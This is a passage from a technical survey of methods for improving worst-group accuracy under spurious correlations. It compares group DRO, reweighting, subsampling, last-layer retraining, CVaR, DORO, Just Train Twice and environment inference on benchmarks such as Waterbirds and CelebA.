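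The max-margin classifier can also combine the two features. If both take the values 1 and −1, and memorising requires much larger parameters than using a shared feature, the classifier gives the background a weight of about 0.7 and the bird about 0.3. It then mislabels a new photograph of a clearly visible bird on an unusual background. With 40 unusual photographs instead of 10, the weights roughly reverse and the classifier labels the new photograph correctly.

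Reweighting would lead a model too small to memorise its training examples to use the bird rather than the background. With equal weight on the two groups, a classifier that uses the background has a weighted error of 50%, while one that uses the bird has 10%. In a model large enough to memorise, both can reach zero training error by memorising the examples they would otherwise get wrong, so reweighting no longer rules out the background. Discarding majority examples still works, because a classifier that uses the bird then has fewer photographs to memorise.

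Bombari and Mondelli prove that a random features model, a network that trains only its last layer, behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty whose strength depends on the number of parameters. Plain ERM can therefore produce some reliance on spurious features even without an explicit penalty.

### Losses in which the weights keep their effect

For classifiers, the weights lose their influence because the usual losses decay exponentially at large margins. Suppose each example has its own feature, so that its margin $m$ grows independently of the others. The logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$ when $m$ is large, so after training for a time $t$, an example with weight $w$ has a margin of about $\log(wt) = \log w + \log t$. Multiplying the weight by ten adds about 2.3 to the margin, an amount that becomes negligible compared with $\log t$ as training continues.

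*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that fall more slowly, like $1/m^\alpha$ for large margins $m$. With $\alpha = 1$, the margin in the same example grows like $(wt)^{1/3}$. Multiplying the weight by ten then makes the margin about 2.2 times as large, however long training lasts. The final direction of a linear classifier therefore depends on the importance weights, and Zhai and colleagues note that their own theorem extends this result to weights that change during training.

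Other methods keep the exponential tail but encourage larger margins on small groups or rare classes, for example by subtracting a constant $s$ from the margin $m$ before computing the loss. In 2019, Kaidi Cao and colleagues proposed a shift proportional to $n^{-1/4}$ for a class with $n$ examples. At large margins, a shift is equivalent to a weight of $e^s$, since $e^{-(m-s)} = e^s e^{-m}$, and its effect fades in the same way.

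Multiplying the margin by a factor $\Delta$ has a lasting effect. If $\Delta$ is 0.5 for the small group and 1 for the large one, examples in the small group need twice the margin to reach the same loss. Kini and colleagues combined shifts and factors in a single loss in 2021 and showed that only the factors change the solution that training approaches. Even with these factors, a larger margin on the 56 training images of waterbirds on land helps the network classify new images only if the margin comes from features that the training and new images share.

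### How far the theorem applies to real networks

Zhai and colleagues call their assumptions strong. In networks wide enough for the linear approximation to hold, the internal features hardly change during training, whereas ordinary networks learn new ones. Their theorem for networks also requires fully connected layers and an activation function with a well-behaved derivative everywhere, which excludes ReLU networks such as ResNet-50. The theorem describes the limit as training continues forever, so it does not rule out a benefit from early stopping.

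Training may also take a long time to approach the limit. In the example with separate features, a tenfold weight still increases the margin by a quarter at $t = 10{,}000$ and by an eighth at $t = 100$ million. This could help explain why group DRO kept an advantage on Waterbirds after 300 epochs, but nobody has shown that it does, and by the same reasoning group DRO should have had some advantage on CelebA, where it had none. Zhai and colleagues also cite 2019 experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which the effect of importance weights on neural networks faded as training went on.

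*Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a thesis on representation learning, restates the theorem and lists three ways around it: very strong regularization, early stopping, and adding or removing training examples. Zhai says the results also hold for Adam, a common optimiser for language models, if the training loss goes to zero. The proof for linear models doesn't directly apply to Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. Its steps therefore need not be combinations of the inputs, and different example weights could lead to different solutions. The thesis illustrates the theorem with the same six digits and a linear model, which doesn't settle whether the results hold for Adam.

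In the theorem, the final solution depends on the starting point $\theta_0$, which pretraining changes. Good pretraining can therefore improve accuracy on small groups, which is why Zhai and colleagues recommend pretraining on large datasets. But if the theorem's other conditions hold, pretraining helps ERM as much as group DRO, so group DRO gains no advantage. Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA networks started from pretrained weights and still ended with the same worst-group accuracy under both methods.

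## Group DRO compared with fixed weights, balanced data and last-layer retraining

Group DRO adjusts the group weights throughout training. If someone knew the right weights beforehand, they could fix them and minimise the weighted loss in the ordinary way. Whether this would produce the same model depends on the shape of the loss.

### When one set of weights is enough

In convex problems, suitable weights always exist. This is Proposition 1 of Sagawa and colleagues. The loss on every example must be continuous and convex in the parameters, and the parameter set and the uncertainty set must both be convex and compact. Let $\theta^*$ have the lowest worst-case risk. Then the uncertainty set contains a distribution $Q^*$ for which

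$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \; E_{(x,y) \sim Q^*}[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

In group DRO, $Q^*$ is a mixture of the groups, and its shares are the fixed weights.

The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses $\theta$ and the other chooses the distribution. The expected loss is convex in $\theta$ and linear in the distribution, so under these conditions the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. There is therefore a pair $(\theta^*, Q^*)$ from which neither player gains by deviating. This means that $Q^*$ is the worst distribution for $\theta^*$, and $\theta^*$ minimizes the expected loss under $Q^*$, as claimed.

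The fixed weights that minimize worst-group risk need not be equal. Suppose two groups have risks $\theta^2$ and $4(\theta - 1)^2$. The worst-group risk is lowest at $\theta = 2/3$, where both risks are about 0.44. Minimizing the weighted average risk gives this solution when the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Equal weights give $\theta = 0.8$, where the risks are 0.64 and 0.16. The correct weights depend on how steeply each risk changes at the solution, not on the group sizes.

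The proposition also guarantees only that $\theta^*$ is one of the minimisers. If two groups have risks $\theta$ and $1 - \theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the robust solution is 0.5 and the matching weights are equal. With equal weights, the average risk is 0.5 for every $\theta$, so training could stop at $\theta = 0$, where one group has a risk of 1. This cannot happen if the risks are strictly convex.

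Without convexity, there may be no suitable weights. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally likely examples and one parameter between 0 and 1. The robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average of the two losses gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. This can happen when the robust solution has a loss of 0.6 on both examples, a second parameter value has losses of 0 and 1, and a third has losses of 1 and 0. For every choice of weights, the weighted average is 0.6 at the robust solution but at most 0.5 at the better of the other two values.

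Sagawa and colleagues point out that even when the weights exist, finding them requires solving the dual of the robust problem, so reweighting is no easier than DRO. Common choices such as inverse group size are heuristics.

### DRO as a search for a training distribution

Deep networks fall outside Proposition 1, but part of the equivalence survives. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, study a slightly more general objective,

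$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \,\{ R_g(\theta) - r_g \},$$

where the constants $r_g$, which they call calibration coefficients, allow some groups a higher risk than others. Setting them all to zero gives group DRO.

Their first theorem shows that if the group risks are differentiable, even if they aren't convex, every local minimum of this objective is a stationary point of the average risk for some mixture of the groups. If no weighted average of the groups' gradients were zero at a point, some direction would lower all the group risks at once. A small step in that direction would lower the maximum, so the point could not be a local minimum. A second theorem extends the result to infinite families of distributions under further conditions.

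However, a stationary point can be a maximum. Słowik and Bottou give an example with two risks, $\tanh(1 + w)$ and $\tanh(1 - w)$, each with a tiny multiple of $w^2$ added. The larger of the two is lowest at $w = 0$, where both are about 0.76, but their equally weighted average has a local maximum there. At $w = 2$, the average has fallen to about 0.12, while the larger risk has risen to nearly 1. Training on the mixture therefore moves away from the robust solution.

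The usual DRO algorithms don't find that solution either. Słowik and Bottou analyse a procedure that repeatedly trains on the current mixture and then raises the weights of high-loss groups. Each round of training ends near a local minimum of a weighted loss, so the procedure can't settle at $w = 0$. It raises the weight of the neglected group until the current minimum disappears, and $w$ then jumps to the other side, where the other group does badly. The counterexamples therefore show that the DRO objective differs from weighted training, but not that DRO algorithms do better in practice. Słowik and Bottou expect the problem to fade in very large networks, where the loss has mostly positive or near-zero curvature along the training path, though they say a definitive statement would need more evidence.

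Conversely, a third theorem shows that any local minimum of a mixture's average risk is also a local minimum of the calibrated objective, if each $r_g$ equals the group's risk at that point. For example, classifier A from the first section has error rates of 2% and 62%. If no available classifier has a lower average error, A is also optimal for calibrated DRO with those rates as the allowances, because a classifier that beat both allowances would have a lower average error than A.

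Anyone using DRO still has to judge which errors are acceptable, and does so by choosing the constants, even if they are left at zero. In Słowik and Bottou's illustration with a linear classifier, ERM classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO classifies 83% and 82% correctly. If one group is hard for a reason that training can't fix, such as bad cameras, plain DRO can make results much worse for every other group for a small gain on that one. Słowik and Bottou recommend first training a separate model for each group. If the results are acceptable, the risks of these models can serve as the constants; otherwise, DRO won't help.

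### Upweighting in the first comparison

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with the most common fixed weighting, which weights each group by the inverse of its frequency. They did this by sampling every group with equal probability. For all three methods in the table, they chose the penalty strength and stopping time that gave the highest worst-group validation accuracy. The figures are worst-group test accuracies in percent, with standard deviations in brackets.

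| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, upweighting achieves most of group DRO's improvement. Group DRO still leads by 3.4 and 5.6 points, which are about 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors if we treat the errors of the two methods as independent. The standard deviations reflect only the limited number of test examples, not the variation between training runs.

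Group DRO had one more setting to tune, the adjustment for group size, which has no effect under fixed weights. Sagawa and colleagues limited tuning of this adjustment to one penalty strength per dataset to keep the comparison fair. The adjustment may still account for group DRO's lead on Waterbirds. In their separate experiments without the adjustment, group DRO reached at most 86.0% on Waterbirds, less than upweighting's 88.0%, although those runs involved less tuning.

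On MultiNLI, by contrast, upweighting did slightly worse than ERM, and group DRO beat upweighting by 12.9 points, or about six standard errors. When groups are sampled equally, each entailment pair with a negation comes up about 23 times per epoch, while a typical pair from the largest group comes up once in two epochs. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that upweighting overemphasises the rare group to the detriment of the others. (They write that the rare group's training accuracy becomes extremely low, but the explanation only makes sense if they mean its loss.) Group DRO can avoid this by lowering the group's weight once its training loss is below the others'.

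One particular set of fixed weights failed here, but others, such as the averages of the weights that group DRO used, might have done as well as group DRO.

### Subsampling and reweighting with more careful tuning

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated the comparison with a larger search and added a cruder method, subsampling. This method keeps the whole smallest group and an equally large random selection from every other group, then trains a model on this subset with ERM. The subset contains 224 of 4,795 images on Waterbirds, 5,548 of 162,770 images on CelebA, and 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs on MultiNLI.

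Reweighting keeps all the training data and balances the minibatches, as Sagawa and colleagues' upweighting does. Like group DRO, both methods need a group label for every training example. Idrissi and colleagues also tried versions that balance only the classes and so need no attribute labels.

They tested 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, ran each combination five times, and chose settings by worst-group validation accuracy. They used the three familiar datasets and CivilComments, a collection of online comments. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic comments, and the attributes record mentions of identities such as a religion. The table gives worst-group test accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over the five runs.

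| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Reweighting by class | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 |
| Subsampling by class | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 |
| Reweighting by group | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
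| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

Among the methods that use group labels, the only statistically significant difference was group DRO's lead on MultiNLI. Subsampling took a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO.

Gaps of two or three points in the table can apparently come from the randomness of training and tuning alone. On MultiNLI, subsampling by class gave a worst-group accuracy 2.7 points lower than ERM's, yet it removed only 309 of the 206,175 training pairs, because the three labels are almost equally common. Removing so few pairs can hardly explain the difference.

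On Waterbirds, subsampling by class cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 without regard to background, so the already small group of landbirds on water shrinks from 184 to about 56. Idrissi and colleagues advise against the method.

Idrissi and colleagues report much higher worst-group accuracy for ERM than Sagawa and colleagues do, with 79.7% instead of 47.8% on CelebA and 85.5% instead of 63.7% on Waterbirds. They also varied the learning rate and batch size, and chose settings by worst-group validation accuracy. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling by group. In these experiments, group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. ERM with a group-labelled validation set averaged 73.5%, while group DRO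 without one averaged 65.6%.

### Why discarding data can work better than reweighting it

Idrissi and colleagues also found that in long training runs, worst-group accuracy under reweighting and group DRO peaked early and then declined, while under subsampling by group it stayed fairly stable. When they considered only models with weak regularization (a small penalty and no early stopping), average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling by group. This fits the theorem on generalised reweighting, which covers changes in the weights but not the removal of examples.

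Idrissi and colleagues argue that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling, because when training stops the model has seen every rare example but only some of the common ones. They report that the model has seen 44% of the common examples in CelebA after three epochs. By their own formula, it has seen 44% after one epoch and more than 80% after three, so the resemblance is weaker than they suggest.

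Imbalance can harm a max-margin classifier in another way. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, under heavy-tailed noise, discarding data until the groups are equal in size lowers the worst-group error of a linear support vector machine. The simplest case has one feature and two classes, centred at −10 and 10. The max-margin threshold lies halfway between the innermost training examples of the two classes. Suppose the chance of a deviation larger than $t$ falls like $1/t^2$. The largest of $n$ deviations then grows like $\sqrt n$, so the innermost example in a class of 3,498 lies about eight times as far from its class centre as the innermost example in a class of 56.

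If the innermost examples lie at −2 and 9, the threshold is at 3.5, and a deviation of 6.5 is enough to misclassify a new example from the small class. With 56 examples in each class, the innermost example of each would deviate inward by about 1, and the threshold would be near 0. This would cut the small class's error rate by more than half. Under normally distributed noise, the large class's innermost example would deviate only about one and a half times as far as the small class's, so balancing the classes would help much less.

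### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that ERM often learns good features but the last layer weights them poorly.

They trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds and tested it on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background. With 95% of the training birds on the matching background, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual images and 93.7% on grey. With every training bird on the matching background, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained and tested on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the other networks could recognise the birds almost as well as one trained without misleading backgrounds. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large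 collection of labelled photographs, which may have supplied much of that ability.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a second test that did not rely on pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half, such as another digit, a garment or a vehicle, and the label followed the harder object. When the easy digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new linear classifier trained on the network's features still recognized the other digits and the garments well. It did worse at telling cars from trucks, unless the easy digit and the label disagreed in at least 1% of the training images.

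The method, deep feature reweighting, has two stages:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Remove the last layer and fit a new one, by logistic regression, on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally large.

For the second stage, Kirichenko and colleagues kept all of the validation set's smallest group and drew the same number of examples from each other group. Because there were few examples relative to features, they used an $\ell_1$ penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced selections and averaged the coefficients. The method discards only the old last layer and the validation examples left out of the balanced selections. It needs group labels for the validation set but not for the training set.

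| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The group DRO figures for the first three datasets match those Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019, so the last two rows apparently come from separate studies with different tuning. The two methods also learn from different data, because group DRO used the validation set only to choose settings, while last-layer retraining fitted coefficients to it. In Waterbirds, the validation set is a fifth of the original training data with the backgrounds balanced, so it should contain roughly 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has labels for the validation data should use them to find a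 better model, not just to tune one.

Retraining the last layer worked significantly worse on data the network had already seen than on held-out examples. This is probably because the network had memorised its few training images of waterbirds on land and already separated them from the landbirds, so those images carried little information about which features work on new ones.

Last-layer retraining takes little compute because the features are computed only once. With 1.2 million images, fitting the new layer took minutes on a single graphics processor. But the new layer can only use features that the network already has. When shape and texture in an image conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training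 a whole network on the altered images raised the share classified by shape to 81.4%.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy, but the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Later work on the method includes *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), on how to weight the loss in the second stage, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025).

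Group DRO's benefit may also come largely from the last layer if ERM's features are good enough. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up in which Izmailov and others found that ERM features were highly competitive with group DRO features on several problems with spurious correlations.

### Where group DRO keeps an advantage

In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, worst-group accuracy averaged over CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments was 82.2% for subsampling by group and 81.3% for both reweighting and group DRO. Group DRO's overall lead therefore comes entirely from MultiNLI. On that dataset, group DRO also beat last-layer retraining by 3 points, even though retraining made additional use of the validation set.

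Idrissi and colleagues offer a conjecture about why MultiNLI differs. Only 7% of its training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the spurious attribute helps with a small part of the data, and a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Balancing removes the correlation, but subsampling discards 96% of the training pairs, and reweighting that stops after a few epochs has a similar drawback. Group DRO can correct a mild correlation with a smaller change in the weights. Their only direct illustration is one sentence pair, which they say they cherry-picked, so the explanation remains a guess.

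Group DRO should help most when the best weights are far from equal and nobody knows them in advance. This agrees with the convex theory, in which equal weights are right only by coincidence. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example and enough regularization to keep the training losses informative. Among the weakly regularized models, subsampling by group averaged 77.3% and group DRO 70.2%.

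Waterbirds may be too easy to reveal such an advantage. A pretrained network reached 89.1% after training on 56 images per group, and Idrissi and colleagues ask whether the benchmarks represent a real problem. On a task that takes many thousands of examples to learn, discarding 95% of the data would probably lower accuracy much more.

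## Training when group labels are missing or wrong

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. For a collection of online comments, someone would have to read each comment and record every identity it mentions. Often these labels exist only for a smaller validation set, and sometimes not at all.

A developer who has group labels for all the data can run group DRO or balance the groups. If only the validation set has group labels, the training method has to identify neglected examples in some other way, but the developer can still measure worst-group accuracy and use it to choose settings. Last-layer retraining also uses the labelled validation data to fit the model's last layer. Without any group labels, the developer can't measure worst-group accuracy and so can't check directly whether a method has worked. Many methods described as working without group labels need them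 for validation.

### A guarantee for every group above a minimum size

When group labels are missing, training methods usually use high loss in their place. CVaR bounds the risk of every group with a share of at least $\alpha$, so a developer can specify a minimum group size without identifying the groups.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, get a similar guarantee from a Pearson divergence ball around the source distribution. If a group makes up a share $a_g$ of the source, the group's distribution weights each example by at most $1/a_g$ relative to the source. These weights average 1 over the source, so their squares average at most $1/a_g$, and the divergence is at most $1/a_g - 1$. A ball with this radius contains the group's distribution, so the group's risk is at most the worst-case risk over the ball.

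Hashimoto and colleagues use the radius $(1/a_{min} - 1)^2$, where $a_{min}$ is the population share of the smallest group to protect. If $a_{min}$ is 10%, their radius is 81, while 9 would be enough. The larger radius makes the bound more pessimistic.

The bound is tight when losses vary little within groups and a lot between them. It is loose when a group with a low average loss contains a few very hard examples, because training then focuses on those examples. This is a serious concern for classification because of Hu and colleagues' theorems.

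### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues had in mind services that keep retraining on their users' data, such as speech recognisers. If a recogniser makes many mistakes on one accent, people with that accent are more likely to stop using it. The next training set contains less of their speech, and the next model may serve them even worse. Let $\lambda_g^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $g$ in round $t$, $\nu(R)$ the fraction who stay when their risk is $R$, and $b_g$ the number of newcomers. Then

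$$\lambda_g^{(t+1)} = \lambda_g^{(t)}\, \nu\big(R_g(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_g.$$

Under ERM, even two groups that start at equal size may not stay equal. In one of the paper's examples, every user in the first group has the value −1 and every user in the second has 1. The model is a single number $\theta$, the loss is the squared distance to the user's value, and a fraction $e^{-R}$ of each group stays, where $R$ is the group's loss. With equal shares, ERM picks $\theta = 0$ and both groups have a loss of 1.

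Suppose the service is at its steady size and the second group happens to make up 51% of the users. ERM moves to $\theta = 0.02$, the losses become 1.04 and 0.96, and 35.3% of the first group stay compared with 38.3% of the second. After equal numbers of newcomers join, the second group's share is 51.1%. While its excess over 50% is small, that excess grows by about a tenth per round, and eventually the model serves only one group. A model that minimises the larger risk would stay at $\theta = 0$, so both groups would keep the same fraction of their users and the second group's share would fall from 51% to 50.37%.

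Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that a group keeps its minimum share if its risk is low enough in every round. For example, a service with 10,000 users might gain 500 newcomers from each of two groups per round and never keep more than 90% of a group. A minority of 2,000 then keeps at least its 20% share if at least 75% of its members stay, because it has at least 2,000 members after the round and the majority has at most 7,700. The condition is hard to verify because it depends on how users react to errors.

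In a simulation, each group gained 1,000 new users per round, and the error rate determined how many users left. One linear classifier did well on both groups, but the best classifier for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. With ERM, accuracy on the minority group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs, while robust training kept it at about 80%.

The second experiment used a keyboard with text completion. Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard-American English. They trained ten models, one for each combination of two training methods and five dialect mixtures. A thousand crowdworkers each retyped ten tweets in an assigned dialect, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system.

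Robust training raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and the fraction who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly lower values for the majority dialect. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the rounds from the survey answers, so nobody left a real service. After robust training, the minority was more satisfied than the majority, apparently because workers cared more about completions of slang than of common words. The training loss doesn't measure that preference, so part of the improvement may be specific to this task.

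### Wrong labels look like minorities

Hashimoto and colleagues warn that outliers can resemble a minority group, since both have high losses. For example, a set of 200 training photographs might contain 188 correctly labelled birds on their usual backgrounds, 10 correctly labelled waterbirds on land, and two landbirds on land that an annotator mislabelled as waterbirds. Early in training, the model relies only on the background and gives a probability of 95% to the bird that the background suggests, so the 10 minority photographs and the two mislabelled ones have the same high loss.

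The loss is then 0.05 on each of the 188 ordinary photographs and 3.0 on each of the other 12. This model cannot distinguish a mislabelled landbird from a real waterbird on land, because both are land scenes labelled "waterbird". CVaR with $\alpha = 0.06$ puts all the weight on these 12 photographs, so the wrong labels get a sixth of the weight although they make up only 1% of the data.

Suppose the model then learns to recognise the birds and gives the 10 waterbirds on land a probability of 90%, which lowers their loss to 0.1 each. The two wrong labels match neither the bird nor the background. If the model gives them a probability of 0.1%, their loss is 6.9 each. If no other photograph has a loss above 0.1, these two now account for 93% of the CVaR, so robust training concentrates on the annotator's mistakes once the model does well on the minority.

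A large group can have more wrong labels than a small group has members. If 1% of CelebA's training labels were wrong, about 1,628 images would be mislabeled, which is more than the 1,387 images of blond men.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, studied the effect of outliers on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. On the full training set of 5,049 records, CVaR and training on a Pearson ball both did worse than ERM, on average and in the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. The researchers then removed the 200 records with the highest ERM loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 records. After that, both robust methods were accurate and stable.

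That result alone is weak evidence, because removing the highest losses also removes genuinely hard cases, which robust training is supposed to upweight. But Zhai and colleagues then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, which barely affected ERM but badly hurt both robust methods.

### Dropping the highest losses first

DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) allows for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data to come from an arbitrary outlier distribution. In every minibatch, it ignores the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest loss and takes the worst case over the rest. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and all 200 photographs in one batch, it would ignore two. Late in training, these would be the two with wrong labels. Early on, all 12 unusual photographs have the same loss, so choosing two of them at random would mostly discard waterbirds on land.

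The table gives the worst-group test accuracies that Zhai and colleagues measured with overlapping groups, such as men, women, white people and people of other races.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Pearson ball | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Pearson ball with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

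DORO raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons on CivilComments and for the Pearson ball on CelebA. On CelebA, the robust methods had much lower average accuracy than ERM, which reached 95.0%, compared with 82.8% for CVaR and 82.2% for the Pearson ball with DORO.

The best settings in the experiments differed from those the theory requires. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so the guarantee requires $\alpha = 0.008$, but both versions of DORO worked best with $\alpha = 0.25$. At that value, the bound covers only groups that make up at least a quarter of the data. In several experiments $\varepsilon$ was 0.01, which is more than the smallest group's share, so DORO could have discarded that group entirely. In a separate test the best $\varepsilon$ was 0.005, which Zhai and colleagues conjecture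 is about the true share of outliers in CelebA.

They also show that the worst-group risk on clean data is at most three times the larger of the DORO risk and $\frac{\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the average squared loss. For $\alpha = 0.008$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, this bound is at least about 27$\sigma$, which is far too large to be useful.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises DORO more directly, noting that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and that its rule for filtering examples can fail even at estimating a mean from data with outliers. For that problem with a squared loss, established robust methods reach an error of order $\varepsilon^{3/4}$, whereas DORO's bound implies only an error of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, these errors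 are about 0.03 and 0.32.

### Learning from an ERM model's mistakes

Robust training recomputes the hardest examples as the model changes. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, choose them only once:

1. Train an identification model with ERM for a limited number of epochs, and collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
2. Train a final model with ERM on the same data, but repeat each of the collected examples $\lambda_{up}$ times per epoch.

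Training of the first model has to stop early because a network that fits every training example leaves no misclassified examples to collect. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked well. The table gives worst-group test accuracies for the settings that had the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
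| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, with a range from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell, for example from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The error set contained about 257 images by Liu and colleagues' figures, and more than half of them showed waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, so the first model may have predicted the more common class too often. Upweighting the images of waterbirds on water also helped, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues left them out of the error set.

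When the researchers replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy was still 86.0%, so the particular images hardly mattered. The error set seems to work as a rough estimate of which groups need more weight.

Keeping the set fixed mattered much more. Updating it every 10 or 20 epochs gave worst-group accuracies of 77.1% and 72.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.8% and 88.6% for updates every 30 or 50 epochs. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of the fixed set, but in CVaR training their share of the highest-loss examples kept changing, between 1% and 10%. Liu and colleagues leave the reason open. One possible reason, suggested by the photograph example, is that an early model's errors include most of the minority, while a later model's errors are increasingly wrong labels and other outliers. A fixed set still upweights wrong labels, but their share of the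 set can't grow during training.

### Inferring environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, also start from a model's mistakes but use them to divide the training data into two parts, called environments. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Keep it fixed and assign the training examples to the environments so that the model is as badly calibrated as possible within them.
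3. Train a new model on these environments with group DRO or another method that uses groups.

The second step measures how the loss in an environment changes when the model's output scores are multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. For example, suppose a reference model uses only the background, is right 95% of the time and always has 95% confidence in its prediction. Over all the data, the derivative of the loss with respect to this factor is zero, so the confidence is right on average. The derivative is −0.15 where background and label agree, because the model should be more confident there, and 2.80 where they disagree. Creager and colleagues prove that, for a model that uses only the spurious feature, separating these two groups gives the largest possible violation.

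With group DRO as the third step, the method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% for ERM to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.9%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 61.6% for ERM, 67.0% for the method and 69.8% for group DRO with the true groups. For that dataset, the researchers used a quicker rule for the second step, which in effect split the examples by whether the reference model had classified them correctly. They also chose settings by worst-group validation accuracy, so the method still used group labels for validation.

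The method depends on a reference model that relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues ran a test with coloured digits, where colour predicted the label well in training but was misleading on the test set. They added label noise to control how well the digit's shape predicted the label. With noise above 20%, ERM relied on colour, and training on the inferred environments helped. With noise below 10%, ERM relied on shape and did well, but the model trained on the inferred environments failed because it learned to ignore shape. Someone who doesn't know which feature is spurious can't easily tell these cases apart.

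### A 2026 method based on class averages

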